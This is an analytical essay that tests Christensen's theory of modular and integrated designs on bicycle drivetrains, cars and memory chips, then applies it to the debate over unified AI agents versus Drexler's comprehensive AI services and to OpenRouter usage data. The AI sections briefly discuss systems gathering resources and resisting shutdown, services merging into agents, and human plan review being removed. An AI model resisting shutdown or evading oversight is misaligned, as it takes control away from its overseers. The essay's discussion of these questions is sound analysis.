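Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, responded in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* on Digitopoly. He thought King and Baatartogtokh should have dropped the 24 cases in which established companies were not improving their products, since the theory is about well-managed companies. He also wanted a stricter test than whether a company floundered, because Christensen was writing about blows from which a company does not recover. He dismissed overshoot as a "side-show", arguing that a company can give its customers exactly what they want and still lose to a newcomer. Baatartogtokh replied in the comments that overshoot is essential to the theory because it explains why established companies leave room for newcomers.

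Gans's defense of disruption may be right, but it doesn't support Christensen's prediction about modular designs. Anyone who drops the idea of overshoot needs another explanation for why modular designs succeed, such as Baldwin and Clark's argument about the value of options.

MIT Sloan Management Review published further responses by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, a business school professor, counted more than 40 articles that had already tested or challenged the theory, and said it has more than four elements. He also objected to using only 79 experts for 77 industries. With so few experts, one person's opinion may have decided many of the answers. King and Baatartogtokh had argued that several random errors would not change their main findings, which is reasonable since 60 of the 77 cases lack overshoot. But their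 argument does not cover a bias that the experts might share, such as a tendency to doubt that their industry's products could ever be too good.

### Shimano and the bicycle drivetrain

Testing Christensen's theory of modular designs requires measuring the designs themselves. Fixson and Park (2007), in *The Power of Integrality*, did so for one industry, bicycle drivetrain parts. They counted how many parts contributed to each job, such as shifting gears, and how many rival parts would fit at each interface. Their data came from a magazine's database of new bicycle models, a mechanics' handbook on which parts fit together, and interviews.

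In the early 1980s a bicycle maker could combine shifters, derailleurs (which move the chain between gears), freewheels, chains, hubs and brake levers from different companies. More than 50 companies sold these parts, and over half made three kinds or fewer. Riders changed gear by adjusting a lever until the chain settled on the right sprocket.

In 1985 the Japanese company Shimano introduced a shifter that clicked into preset positions. To make each click move the chain exactly one sprocket, Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain together, and these parts no longer worked with other companies' parts. SunTour, Campagnolo and Sachs-Huret brought out their own incompatible systems over the next two years. In 1989 Shimano introduced a freewheel that let riders change gear while pedaling hard, which added the hub to its integrated set.

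The next table shows how quickly the industry changed. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The ranges cover the six kinds of part.

| | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road bicycles with all six parts from one company | 13.4% | 38.8% | Over 90% |
| Mountain bicycles with all six parts from one company | 7.0% | 46.8% | Over 90% |
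| Concentration, road | 1,150–2,700 | 2,400–4,420 | 4,150–4,220 |
| Concentration, mountain | 1,310–4,350 | 3,060–7,620 | 6,380–6,790 |

By 1990, 57% of road bike models and almost 80% of mountain bike models used Shimano parts. These are shares of models, not sales, so they may overstate or understate Shimano's success, but the change is too large for that to alter the conclusion.

The order of events suggests that the design changed the industry. In 1985, Shimano was one of several leading companies and had no dominant position to exploit. Its market share rose after it introduced the new system. Fixson and Park found no significant difference in how much the three main companies advertised in the leading magazine, and all three sold parts across the price range. Shimano did give dealers free tools and training, which helped them sell and repair the new parts.

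Incompatibility could have driven out small companies even if the new shifters were only slightly better. Specialists could no longer supply a chain or a freewheel for any bicycle with a Shimano set. But incompatibility alone was not enough. In the early 1980s Shimano had launched an incompatible set of parts designed to reduce air drag. Most customers saw little value in it, and dealers resented having to buy special tools. Shimano went back to interchangeable parts.

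These two launches support Christensen fairly well. The same company tried an integrated design twice, and succeeded when the design improved something riders cared about. Mountain bikers had particular reason to want better shifting because they needed to keep their hands on the handlebars over rough ground. Christensen's theory allows for a return to integrated designs when needs rise like this.

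Shimano's success with road bicycles fits Christensen's theory less easily. The company introduced the clicking shifter on road bicycles first, and Fixson and Park see this as a deliberate move by one company, not a response to new customer demands. Riders may have been dissatisfied with the old shifters all along, but then the theory needs an explanation for why a modular industry had served them until 1985. Perhaps nobody had yet worked out how to make a better integrated product. In that case, the timing of the change depended on an invention as well as on customers' needs.

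### Carmakers and chipmakers

In *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration*, Nicholas Argyres and Lyda Bigelow studied the early American car industry from 1920 to 1931. They argue that as carmakers settled on a common basic design, components became more standardized and easier to buy from suppliers. In-house production declined, and makers of expensive cars were more integrated than other carmakers. Both findings fit Christensen's theory, but neither depends on customers having more performance than they could use.

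In the late 1990s and early 2000s, carmakers tried to copy the computer industry by making cars more modular, outsourcing more of the work and investing in services for customers (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015). The strategy did not deliver what they wanted. In 2004, Christensen had used cars to illustrate the move to modules, so this failure counts against one of his own examples.

MacDuffie (2013) compared two carmakers' modular projects. One company took computers as its model, concentrated on achieving a modular design, and had trouble learning how its modules affected one another. The other worked toward modularity gradually and kept close, partly integrated relationships with its suppliers. The first company's trouble resembles Boeing's with the 787.

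Memory chips allow a cleaner test of integrated ownership because companies' chips of the same generation are nearly identical, so customers' preferences for one company's product matter less. *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner, 2012) followed all 36 companies in this market from 1974 to 2005, through 12 generations of chips. Companies that made their own components brought new generations to market faster on average. Their advantage was larger when a generation changed how the components fit together than when it only improved the components, as Henderson and Clark's work on chip-printing machines would suggest.

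Companies that bought components also did better if they studied them in their own laboratories. Most of this benefit went to companies that bought all their components, and little to those that made some and bought others. This pattern supports Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt's argument that a company can gain by knowing more than it makes, but limits where the argument applies.

Speed to market is not the same as profit, and memory chip buyers could not pay for a more integrated product because they all got essentially the same chips. Still, the industry's age alone can't easily explain the results, because the value of integration depended on what kind of change came next, and such changes kept coming for three decades.

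Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, asked why some chip companies stayed integrated while the wider industry divided into specialists. Using data on individual companies, he found that the integrated companies put more emphasis on systemic innovations, which require changes at several stages of production at once. They also did business with specialists at some stages.

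### Paying to stay ready

Constance Helfat and Miguel Campo-Rembado offer a theoretical explanation in *Integrative Capabilities, Vertical Integration, and Innovation Over Successive Technology Lifecycles* (2016). In their model, a major innovation requires design and manufacturing to change together. An integrated company can manage this because its staff already know how to coordinate. Once the technology becomes standardized, specialists enter with lower costs, since they don't have to pay for that coordination. The integrated company can then either break itself up or accept lower profits, and even losses, until the next system-wide change.

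Suppose staying integrated costs a company $10 million a year more than specializing, and being ready for the next major change is worth $80 million. Ignoring interest, the company should stay integrated if it expects the change within eight years. If it has only an even chance of benefiting, readiness is worth $40 million on average, and the limit falls to four years. A company that has already dismantled its teams may decide differently, because it would have to pay to rebuild them.

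Helfat describes the choice similarly in *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry*, from the Tuck School of Business. Managers who expect technology to stay standardized for a long time have little reason to bear the extra costs, while those who expect a new technology that needs close coordination may choose to.

Helfat and Campo-Rembado's argument is a theoretical model, so it still needs testing. The chip companies Kapoor studied behaved roughly as the model predicts, but they may have stayed integrated because they were already good at systemic innovation. A stronger test would follow integrated companies through a quiet period and the next big change, to see whether they first earned less than specialists and then more. Christensen's theory doesn't depend on that early shortfall. It predicts that integrated companies survive by serving customers who still want better products,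 so evidence that they earned less than specialists from those same customers would favor Helfat and Campo-Rembado.

### Larger markets and better coordination

In *The vanishing hand*, the economic historian Richard Langlois (2003) builds on Adam Smith's idea that people divide work more finely as markets grow to explain the rise of specialists. American merchants in the early 19th century traded in almost anything, because few places had enough customers to support a specialist. As trade grew after 1815, more of them began to concentrate on one commodity or function. Langlois's explanation does not refer to overshoot or integrated product designs.

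Langlois argues that large integrated corporations, which seem to contradict this story, were a temporary solution. The historian Alfred Chandler had shown how they came to dominate American industry in the late 19th century, after railroads and the telegraph connected local markets. In Langlois's account, new factories needed a fast, steady flow of materials that the markets of the time could not coordinate, so managers did. As markets grew further and the institutions that support trade improved, companies could buy more of what they had once needed to make.

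In a small market whose customers have all the performance they can use, Christensen's theory predicts that modular products and specialists should take over, while Langlois's suggests that there may be too few sales to support many specialists. Langlois would expect specialists to grow in a large market even if its customers still want better products. The PC industry of the 1980s seems to fit Langlois's prediction better, as does the simulation by Malerba and colleagues, in which chip companies benefited from sales outside the computer industry.

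The early car industry fits both explanations. Makers of expensive cars may have stayed integrated because their customers wanted higher performance or unusual components, as Christensen, and Argyres and Bigelow, would say. But expensive cars sold in smaller numbers, which gave specialist suppliers less reason to develop parts for them. Comparing expensive cars that sold well with cheap ones that sold poorly could help separate the two explanations.

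The market for mountain bikes grew rapidly while their drivetrains became more integrated, so growing markets do not always lead to more specialization. Langlois allows for such exceptions. He cites Nicolas Hayek, who combined the remains of the fragmented Swiss watch industry into one integrated company in the 1980s, after Japanese electronic watches had made its mechanical skills obsolete. Hayek had to reorganize the industry quickly, and central ownership was the most effective way to do so.

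### Which way industries move

Most published studies describe a move from integrated to modular designs, or from integrated companies to specialists. Fixson and Park's review of this research covers computers, internet browsers, college textbooks and mortgage banking, where specialists took over stages that single firms had once combined. Electronic controls for machine tools also became more modular between 1962 and 1997, although a microprocessor introduced in 1969 made them more integrated for a few years.

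Moves back toward integration are less common in this research but well documented. Shimano made such a move in product design, and Hayek made one in ownership. Macher and Mowery (2004), in *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries*, found that chemical companies were bringing stages of production back together after decades of specialization, while computer and chip companies were becoming more specialized. The disk drive industry moved toward specialists and later back toward integrated companies.

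Charles Fine, whose work Fixson and Park discuss, argued that industries swing between integrated and modular forms. Melissa Schilling's theory allows a product to move in either direction and settle anywhere between the two. The evidence favors Schilling's view, because few industries have gone through several full swings. Chipmaking comes closest. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabless IDMs Redefine The Leading Edge*, the industry has switched between customized and standardized chips every ten years, but large companies that now design chips for their own systems are disrupting that pattern.

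These studies can't provide a reliable estimate of how often industries shift between integrated and modular designs. Fixson and Park chose bicycles because they were unusual, while other researchers chose computers because the move to modules was striking. The length of a study also affects the result. An industry may appear to move steadily toward specialists over a century, but a study of only ten of those years might show the opposite. A fair count would start with a random sample of industries and measure product design and ownership separately at fixed intervals.

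## Comprehensive AI services and what the theory predicts for them

AI developers face the same choice as makers of bicycles and computers. They can build a unified agent, one general system that plans and carries out a wide range of tasks itself, or combine AI services, separate systems with bounded tasks. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that AI could surpass people at every kind of task without anyone building a unified agent. He called this prospect comprehensive AI services.

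### Services that build services

A service in Drexler's sense does a bounded task with limited time and resources. His main example is translation. A translation system may need deep knowledge of chemistry or history to translate well, but it has no goal beyond translating the text it is given.

No fixed list of services could cover everything people want, so the proposal depends on services that develop other services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating rooms. One service would ask the staff what they need, others would design, train and test a system, and another would monitor it in use and collect its errors for the next version. Each of these jobs is also bounded. Drexler argued that the ability to produce new services on request makes the whole collection general, even if no single system in it is general.

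Agents are one kind of product among others. A self-driving car plans and acts, so it is an agent, but it does not learn on its own. Its maker gathers experience from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. With a thousand cars, the maker gains experience a thousand times as fast as with one, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much.

Drexler expected AI research to advance in a similar way, with developers automating the ordinary steps of research one at a time and the resulting tools speeding up the next round. Many writers had instead imagined an agent that improves itself by rewriting its own program.

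### Why Drexler prefers services

Drexler saw no compelling practical need for a unified agent. Companies and governments want cars driven and spacecraft designed, but they don't need the same system to do both. Any technique that let an agent improve itself could also help developers build better services. Putting the whole development process inside an agent would hide the process without improving it.

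Drexler also thought services would be safer. AI safety researchers have long worried that almost any open-ended goal would give a capable system reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. A system with a short task gains little from either. Drexler added that the components of a system trained hard for its task "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", because such training discourages wasted effort.

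Other safeguards come from the connections between services. Developers can limit the information a service receives and test it alone before release. They can have separately built systems propose rival plans and look for mistakes in each other's work.

Drexler thought criminals could use AI services to do harm, and companies could build products that please the people they harm. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected somebody to build a self-modifying general agent eventually unless others prevented it. He hoped that powerful security services would exist by then.

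### Would a single trained system do better?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably come first. But he expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once developers could build one, according to the economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Shah cited the recent history of machine learning, in which engineers built image recognition and translation systems from separately designed stages until networks trained end to end, from raw input to final output, did better. End-to-end training adjusts the whole network in response to errors in the final result, so its parts can learn to pass along whatever information helps. Designers of separate stages have to guess what that information will be.

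Shah later added that a single system needs enough data, computing power and capacity to outperform an assembled one, and that harder tasks need more of all three. He expected that, at any given time, assembled systems would do the hardest tasks while single systems took over the easier ones. He also thought assembled systems would cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

Drexler replied that broad ability involves many tasks with different inputs, outputs and measures of success. It is unclear what it would mean to train one system end to end to drive cars, hold conversations and do AI research. He told Shah that direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek are probably sparse, so training one system on both would gain little.

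A result in statistics shows when learning things together helps. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, favor specialized systems but discuss this result, Stein's paradox, as an argument for general ones. Suppose someone wants to estimate $p$ unrelated quantities and has one measurement $x_i$ of each, with random error of variance 1. Using each measurement alone seems best. But if $p$ is at least 3, the estimate

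$$\hat{\theta}_i=\left(1-\frac{p-2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right)x_i$$

has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. For ten quantities that are all really zero, the expected total falls from 10 to 2. If the true values are far from zero, the gain almost disappears. A similar formula pulls the estimates toward their average, and it helps most when the quantities are alike.

The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of one unusual quantity can get worse. By analogy, a general system could do better overall while a specialist still does better at an unusual task. El-Mhamdi and his coauthors add that the argument leaves out the computing required and depends on all the data being safe to learn from. Someone who corrupts part of a shared data set can damage a general system's work on many tasks.

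Language models have since settled part of the dispute in Shah's favor. One model can now translate, write programs and hold a conversation, although Drexler had doubted that training a single system on radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage. In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general such models would become.

### Driving software

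Self-driving cars are a narrower comparison because developers have built both integrated and modular versions of their software. In a modular design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses a path. The object list is an interface. Engineers can check whether it includes a particular cyclist and improve the perception stage without rewriting the planner.

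The planner, however, can use only what is on the list. If the list gives a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, the planner cannot allow for it. An end-to-end network can learn to use that clue if its training includes enough similar cases. Drexler gave a driving example that favors separate components. Children chase balls often on playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a model of human behavior trained in many settings may predict this behavior better than a system trained only on driving.

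Companies have moved in different directions. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 with software built as a series of stages, while Tesla adopted an end-to-end network for city driving in its driver-assistance software in 2024. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, reports that the industry adopted end-to-end designs very early and has gradually shifted toward modular ones. He gives no figures, and Tesla's change does not fit his account.

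The evidence from driving therefore neither confirms nor refutes Shah's claim. Comparing the two companies' safety records would not settle it, because Waymo uses laser sensors and detailed maps while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. A fair test would run both kinds of software with the same sensors on the same roads, and count failures separately for ordinary and rare situations. Shah's view implies that the end-to-end system should pull ahead in ordinary situations first. Engineers can also train the stages together and still keep the object list for checking, so the best design may combine the two approaches.

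### Tasks that don't divide, and services that join up

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people could divide many complex tasks. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he used the essay itself as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations and reading, and he revised it as he went. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another service to write the essay.

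Ngo did not object to modules themselves, but he expected training to produce better divisions than people could specify or even understand. He noted that if every useful internal part counted as a service, the lobes of the human brain would be services too, and their combination could still be dangerous.

He also expected pressure to remove people from the process. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company's AI services could merge into a single system told to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Even without a merger, the service that chooses and combines the others would need broad knowledge and long-range plans, so it could become much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

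Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and give them access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not count this as the dangerous kind of unified agent, since people could read each plan before the system acted on it. Dai answered that someone in a hurry could remove that step.

Dai's objection weakens Drexler's hope of preparing defenses in advance, which requires a period when powerful services exist but comparable agents do not. Drexler argued that general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs, but joining services together may not require any. Current AI agents are evidence for Dai's view. A typical harness, the software around a model, runs the model in a loop of planning, using tools and checking the results.

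Drexler had conceded part of this in 2019, when he wrote that coupled services might develop unintended, agent-like behavior and that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes. If such training worked best for very broad systems, developers might be unable to identify or test those systems' separate functions. He later told Shah that services could exchange opaque vectors (lists of numbers that encode information for the models) and could train together on tasks they often share. Shah replied that each such step makes the whole system harder to inspect. Services coupled in these ways would lose much of the safety advantage that Drexler claimed for them.

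### A comparison with firms

Hanson thinks the critics underestimate how hard it is to make one large system do everything. Most scholars today do not think that capitalism, even without regulation, would end with the few giant firms Marx expected. A company usually does better to do work itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson adds that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and he expects larger ones to need more.

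The comparison gives a reason to expect some division of labor in AI, but it doesn't show where the divisions will be. Firms stay limited partly because managers can absorb only so much information and employees have their own interests, and neither limit obviously applies to parts of one trained network. Hanson's evidence is also about ownership, and one company could run a thousand separate services, just as IBM once made nearly every module of the System/360.

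### Drexler's essays since 2025

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler adds that small models take less computation to train, relative to their size, than large ones. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, multiplied by the amount of training data. Larger models need proportionally more data, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. The computation for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or ten times as many parameters in total. Drexler expects large general models to take on the specialized role of coordinating small specialist models.

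This comparison overstates the specialists' advantage, because they would all need some of the same knowledge. Suppose each small model uses 40 billion parameters for general language and reasoning and 10 billion for its specialty. The 100 models would then hold 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, about twice as much as the large model instead of ten times. This split is made up, but any overlap reduces the advantage.

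Drexler says specialized components with defined interfaces would make AI easier to understand. But he expects models to switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, which people can't read. He also acknowledges the risk that a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

Drexler's more recent retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes how people might control such systems. Competing models would propose plans, and people would choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialized systems would then carry out the work within fixed budgets while others monitored them. He compares this to the organizations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where nobody understood every detail. He also writes that systems with many components have become dominant, citing a 2024 article by Berkeley researchers.

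Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler in *Import AI 441* with realizing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. This is partly fair, since many AI products combine models with tools and other software. But the models at their center are far more general than the services Drexler described in 2019.

### Three meanings of "integrated"

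People call an AI system integrated for at least three reasons, and a system can be integrated in one way but not in another.

| What is integrated | What it means | What a modular alternative looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Training adjusts all its parts together | Separately trained models that exchange text or data |
| The model and its harness | Developers design the model, its tools and the software that runs them to suit one another | A harness that works with any company's model |
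| The company | One firm owns several layers, such as chips, models and applications | Different firms supply each layer |

Christensen's prediction about product design applies to the trained model and to its fit with the harness. It doesn't cover whether one company owns several layers, which is vertical integration. A unified agent can still use outside tools. For example, it might plan a trip itself but call a separate service to convert currencies. Most real products therefore fall between a fully unified agent and a set of separate services.

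### What Christensen's theory predicts

Christensen's theory implies that unified AI agents should lead on tasks where AI falls short of what users need, and that services should lead where AI is more than good enough. On difficult tasks, a fixed interface between services can discard information that would have improved the result, as Ngo feared with his essay. Where AI is more accurate than users need, that loss matters less than cost.

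Suppose a unified agent processes 99% of a company's invoices correctly, and a set of services processes 97% correctly at a fifth of the cost. If the company needs 95%, it should choose the services. Now suppose engineers need to find 90% of the flaws in a bridge design, and the agent finds 60% while the services find 45%. The engineers should choose the agent, though they would still have to check its work.

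Drexler and Shah expect different results.

| | Tasks where AI falls short | Tasks where AI is more than good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen's theory | Unified agents | Services |
| Drexler | Services | Services |
| Shah | Assembled services on the hardest tasks | Single trained systems |

Shah's view is nearly the reverse of Christensen's. He expects people to divide a task when no single model can yet do all of it. Both could be right about different tasks. Dividing the work may be the only option when a task is far beyond any one model, while a unified agent may have the advantage when one model can almost do the whole task.

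The second half of the prediction also has a weakness specific to AI. Modular products usually win late customers partly by offering variety, but a general model can provide variety without separate parts, because users can give it different instructions. If one model also becomes cheap enough to run, customers with simple needs may have little reason to switch to services.

As with the industrial cases, a fair test has to settle how much accuracy users need before looking at what they choose.

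### Do AI components have workable interfaces?

Even if AI is good enough for a task, services can take over only if they fit together reliably. Christensen and Raynor's three conditions are easier to meet for some AI components than for others.

A buyer can specify a speech-to-text service fairly well by naming the languages, the background noise and an acceptable error rate. A contract-review service is harder to specify because the buyer wants good judgment and may not know which details matter until the service misses one.

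Verifiability also depends on the task. Drexler expects AI to write programs with proofs that a computer can check, which would give buyers strong evidence that a program meets its specification. Legal advice has no comparable check, so a contract service could pass thousands of test cases and still fail on an unusual clause.

Predictability is the hardest condition to meet. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI components "do not mix modularly". It compares combining them to blending a soup, unlike connecting Lego bricks, which leaves each brick unchanged. Its example is fine-tuning, in which a company trains another firm's model further on its own data. Nobody can then easily separate what each company contributed. The argument is conceptual, and it applies less to a system that sends a request to a separate model and gets text back, because the system's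 owner can still replace that model.

Even separate models can interact in unexpected ways. A supplier's update may break a product that depends on the old version. Models trained on overlapping data may also make the same mistakes, which would weaken the independent checks that Drexler relies on. Suppose one model makes errors in 10% of cases and another catches 90% of those errors, leaving errors in 1% of cases. If half of the errors come from shared training data, and the checker misses all of those but still catches 90% of the rest, errors remain in 5.5% of cases.

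Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether explanations remain reliable across a chain of suppliers. They connected small neural networks so that each used the outputs of earlier ones, then estimated how much each original input affected the final result. They made one estimate with access to the whole system and another by combining separate explanations from each network. The two estimates agreed less as the chains grew longer and wider. In a hiring system, a rejected applicant who relied on the combined explanation would have to change more to get a different decision than one who relied on the whole-system explanation.

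The experiment used artificial data and simple networks, so its results don't show how large the problem is in commercial systems. The problem arises because suppliers can't examine one another's models. A company that owned every service could avoid it, so services may be easier to inspect when one firm owns them all.

### The hardest tasks and the least visible systems

The prediction has a worrying implication for safety, though this is an unproven inference. If unified agents lead wherever AI falls short and are harder to inspect than services, people will tend to use the less inspectable systems for the hardest tasks. Such tasks, which include designing drugs, planning military operations and developing more capable AI, often have the highest stakes. Drexler's argument that nobody has a compelling reason to build a unified agent would then fail for the tasks where safety matters most.

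Some buyers may refuse a system they can't inspect. A hospital, for example, might reject a more accurate diagnostic agent because its doctors can't tell when to trust it. If the hospital needs inspectability as well as accuracy, a system of services may perform better overall even while AI remains inadequate. But analysts would have to include inspectability in the measure of performance beforehand.

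Strict safety requirements strengthen this objection. Sifakis writes that critical systems need to have no more than about one failure in 100 million hours, which current AI components cannot achieve. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take about 14 months to cover that many hours, and engineers might need to start again after a major software update. Testing the finished system is a slow way to show that it is safe enough. With separate components, engineers could prove some properties of each part. A modular design could therefore win because the product is not yet safe enough, contrary to Christensen's rule.

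Regulators could also require developers to use systems that outsiders can audit. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act places more restrictions on some specialized models than on general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye. If they are right, regulation could push companies toward general systems.

People might also accept a slower system in return for more control. Hanson quotes the writer Peter McCluskey, who considered a search for a cancer cure in which people check each part of the work. McCluskey thought the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with a unified agent. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

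## Whether AI models are already good enough for their users

Christensen's theory can favor either a unified agent or services for a task, depending on whether AI already does that task well enough. The answer can differ between tasks, even for the same customer, because a model that translates a restaurant menu perfectly may still fail to write the software that runs other models.

### Four signs of overshoot

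An observer can choose a task now, before either design has won it, and watch for four signs of overshoot:

- Users keep their current model when a better one comes out.
- The extra price buyers pay for the best model shrinks.
- Cheaper, weaker models gain share on that task.
- Buyers choose a model for its price, speed or privacy instead of its quality.

Each sign can have another cause. People may keep an old model because switching is inconvenient. Competition can lower the price of the best model while buyers still want a better one. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models limit what AI companies can charge even when those models don't win market share. The signs are more convincing when several appear together on one task, but they concern only what users need. A cheap model can be as general as an expensive one, so its success doesn't show that buyers prefer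 services.

### Whose choices the data record

Most public data on how people choose between models come from OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Two studies from December 2025 analyze its records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's public figures with data on business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by people at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers over 100 trillion tokens. Its breakdown by task comes from software that classified about 0.25% of requests.

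OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many are young companies that make apps, and by late 2025 programming accounted for about half of their tokens. Because they chose a service that makes switching easy, they probably try new models sooner than most companies do, which makes overshoot look rarer than it is. They probably also notice cheap models sooner, which makes overshoot look more common. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The Azure data include more established companies but end in June 2025 and cover mostly OpenAI's models.

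### Do users still move to better models?

Demirer and colleagues rated models with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 at the end of the year. The average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly level, even though the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Buyers who already had all the performance they wanted would have kept the same quality and paid far less. A later version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes that firms were upgrading to more capable models as prices fell.

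Few users bought the best model, however. In December 2025, about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less, although the best model scored above 0.7. Either these models were good enough for their users, or the users wanted better ones but not at their price.

Users switched to new models quickly. None of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. People with programming and legal requests switched faster than those with trivia and marketing requests. In *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*, Cawley (2026) describes users still dropping old models quickly in September 2026.

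About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models were the first to solve a problem the early users had, and that those users then built their work around them. If so, the models may already have been good enough for that problem. But users who stayed because rebuilding their software would be expensive would look the same in the data.

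### The price of the best model

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares prices in three tiers of the market. The price of an economy model halves in about 1.1 years and that of a mid-tier model in about 1.55 years. Flagship prices show no clear trend, because models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. If flagship prices had stayed level, their premium over economy models would have grown more than sixfold in three years. This suggests that buyers still want better models.

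Sellers set list prices, so a high price is evidence that users need the more expensive model only if they pay it. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, set out to test Christensen's idea on about six weeks of OpenRouter data. Around 80% of tokens went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more.

Token counts understate how important the expensive models are. Suppose the cheap group averages $0.30, the expensive group $5 and the models in between $2. The expensive models, with 3.3% of tokens, would then account for about 22% of spending. A few weeks of data also can't show whether that share is growing or shrinking.

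Longer records show that buyers in 2026 no longer put all their savings into better models, as they had seemed to do in 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in early January with one in mid-November. Paid use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell 83%. Part of the fall may come from agents that read the same text repeatedly, since sellers charge much less for text a model has already processed. Cheap models also improved, so a buyer could pay less without accepting lower quality than the year before.

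### Cheap models, task by task

Open-weight models are the main cheap alternative. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. At Vercel, which runs a similar service, their share reached 56% in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

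Overall shares of use can mislead because they also change when the mix of tasks changes. If open-weight models handle 60% of roleplay and 20% of everything else, and roleplay grows from a quarter of all use to half, their total share rises from 30% to 40% without anyone switching models. Comparing shares within the same task over time avoids this.

In roleplay, where people write stories or talk with invented characters, closed models' share of tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. That looks like overshoot, but some users may have switched to get content that better closed models block. Many open-weight models have fewer content restrictions, and about 15% of roleplay tokens involved adult material.

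In programming, people still used mostly closed models, and Anthropic received more than 60% of spending for most of the period. That figure excludes xAI, which gave its models away for a time. Its Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model designed to be fast and cheap, overtook Anthropic's models among programmers on OpenRouter soon after its release in August 2025. Many programmers evidently had routine work for which a cheaper model was good enough, though a free model also attracts people who are only curious.

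The result is clearer for translation, where users in late 2025 chose models with an average score of 0.32, the lowest of twelve categories, against 0.51 for programming. They paid about $0.17 per million input tokens, while people working on search engine optimization paid $1.40. About half of translation use was tagged as "language resources", which suggests that users were looking up and rephrasing passages more than translating long documents. Translators of contracts or novels may need much more capable models.

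Legal requests were even cheaper, at $0.16, but the people making them adopted new models quickly, so low prices alone don't show that people have stopped caring about quality.

Price matters most between companies that run the same open-weight model. When one of them charges 10% less, its use rises by about 11%, partly because OpenRouter's software steers requests toward cheaper suppliers. Across different models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, which hides some of the effect of price, but buyers are still far from treating all models as equivalent.

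Brand and trust may also keep buyers with closed models. MIT Sloan reports a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, yet accounted for only 20% of the tokens used on OpenRouter. Buyers who paid more may have needed the extra performance, but they may also have wanted better support or worried about privacy, which test scores don't measure.

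Companies don't necessarily pick a separate model for each task. On Azure, more than half used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest did over 90% of their work with one.

### Where agents still fail

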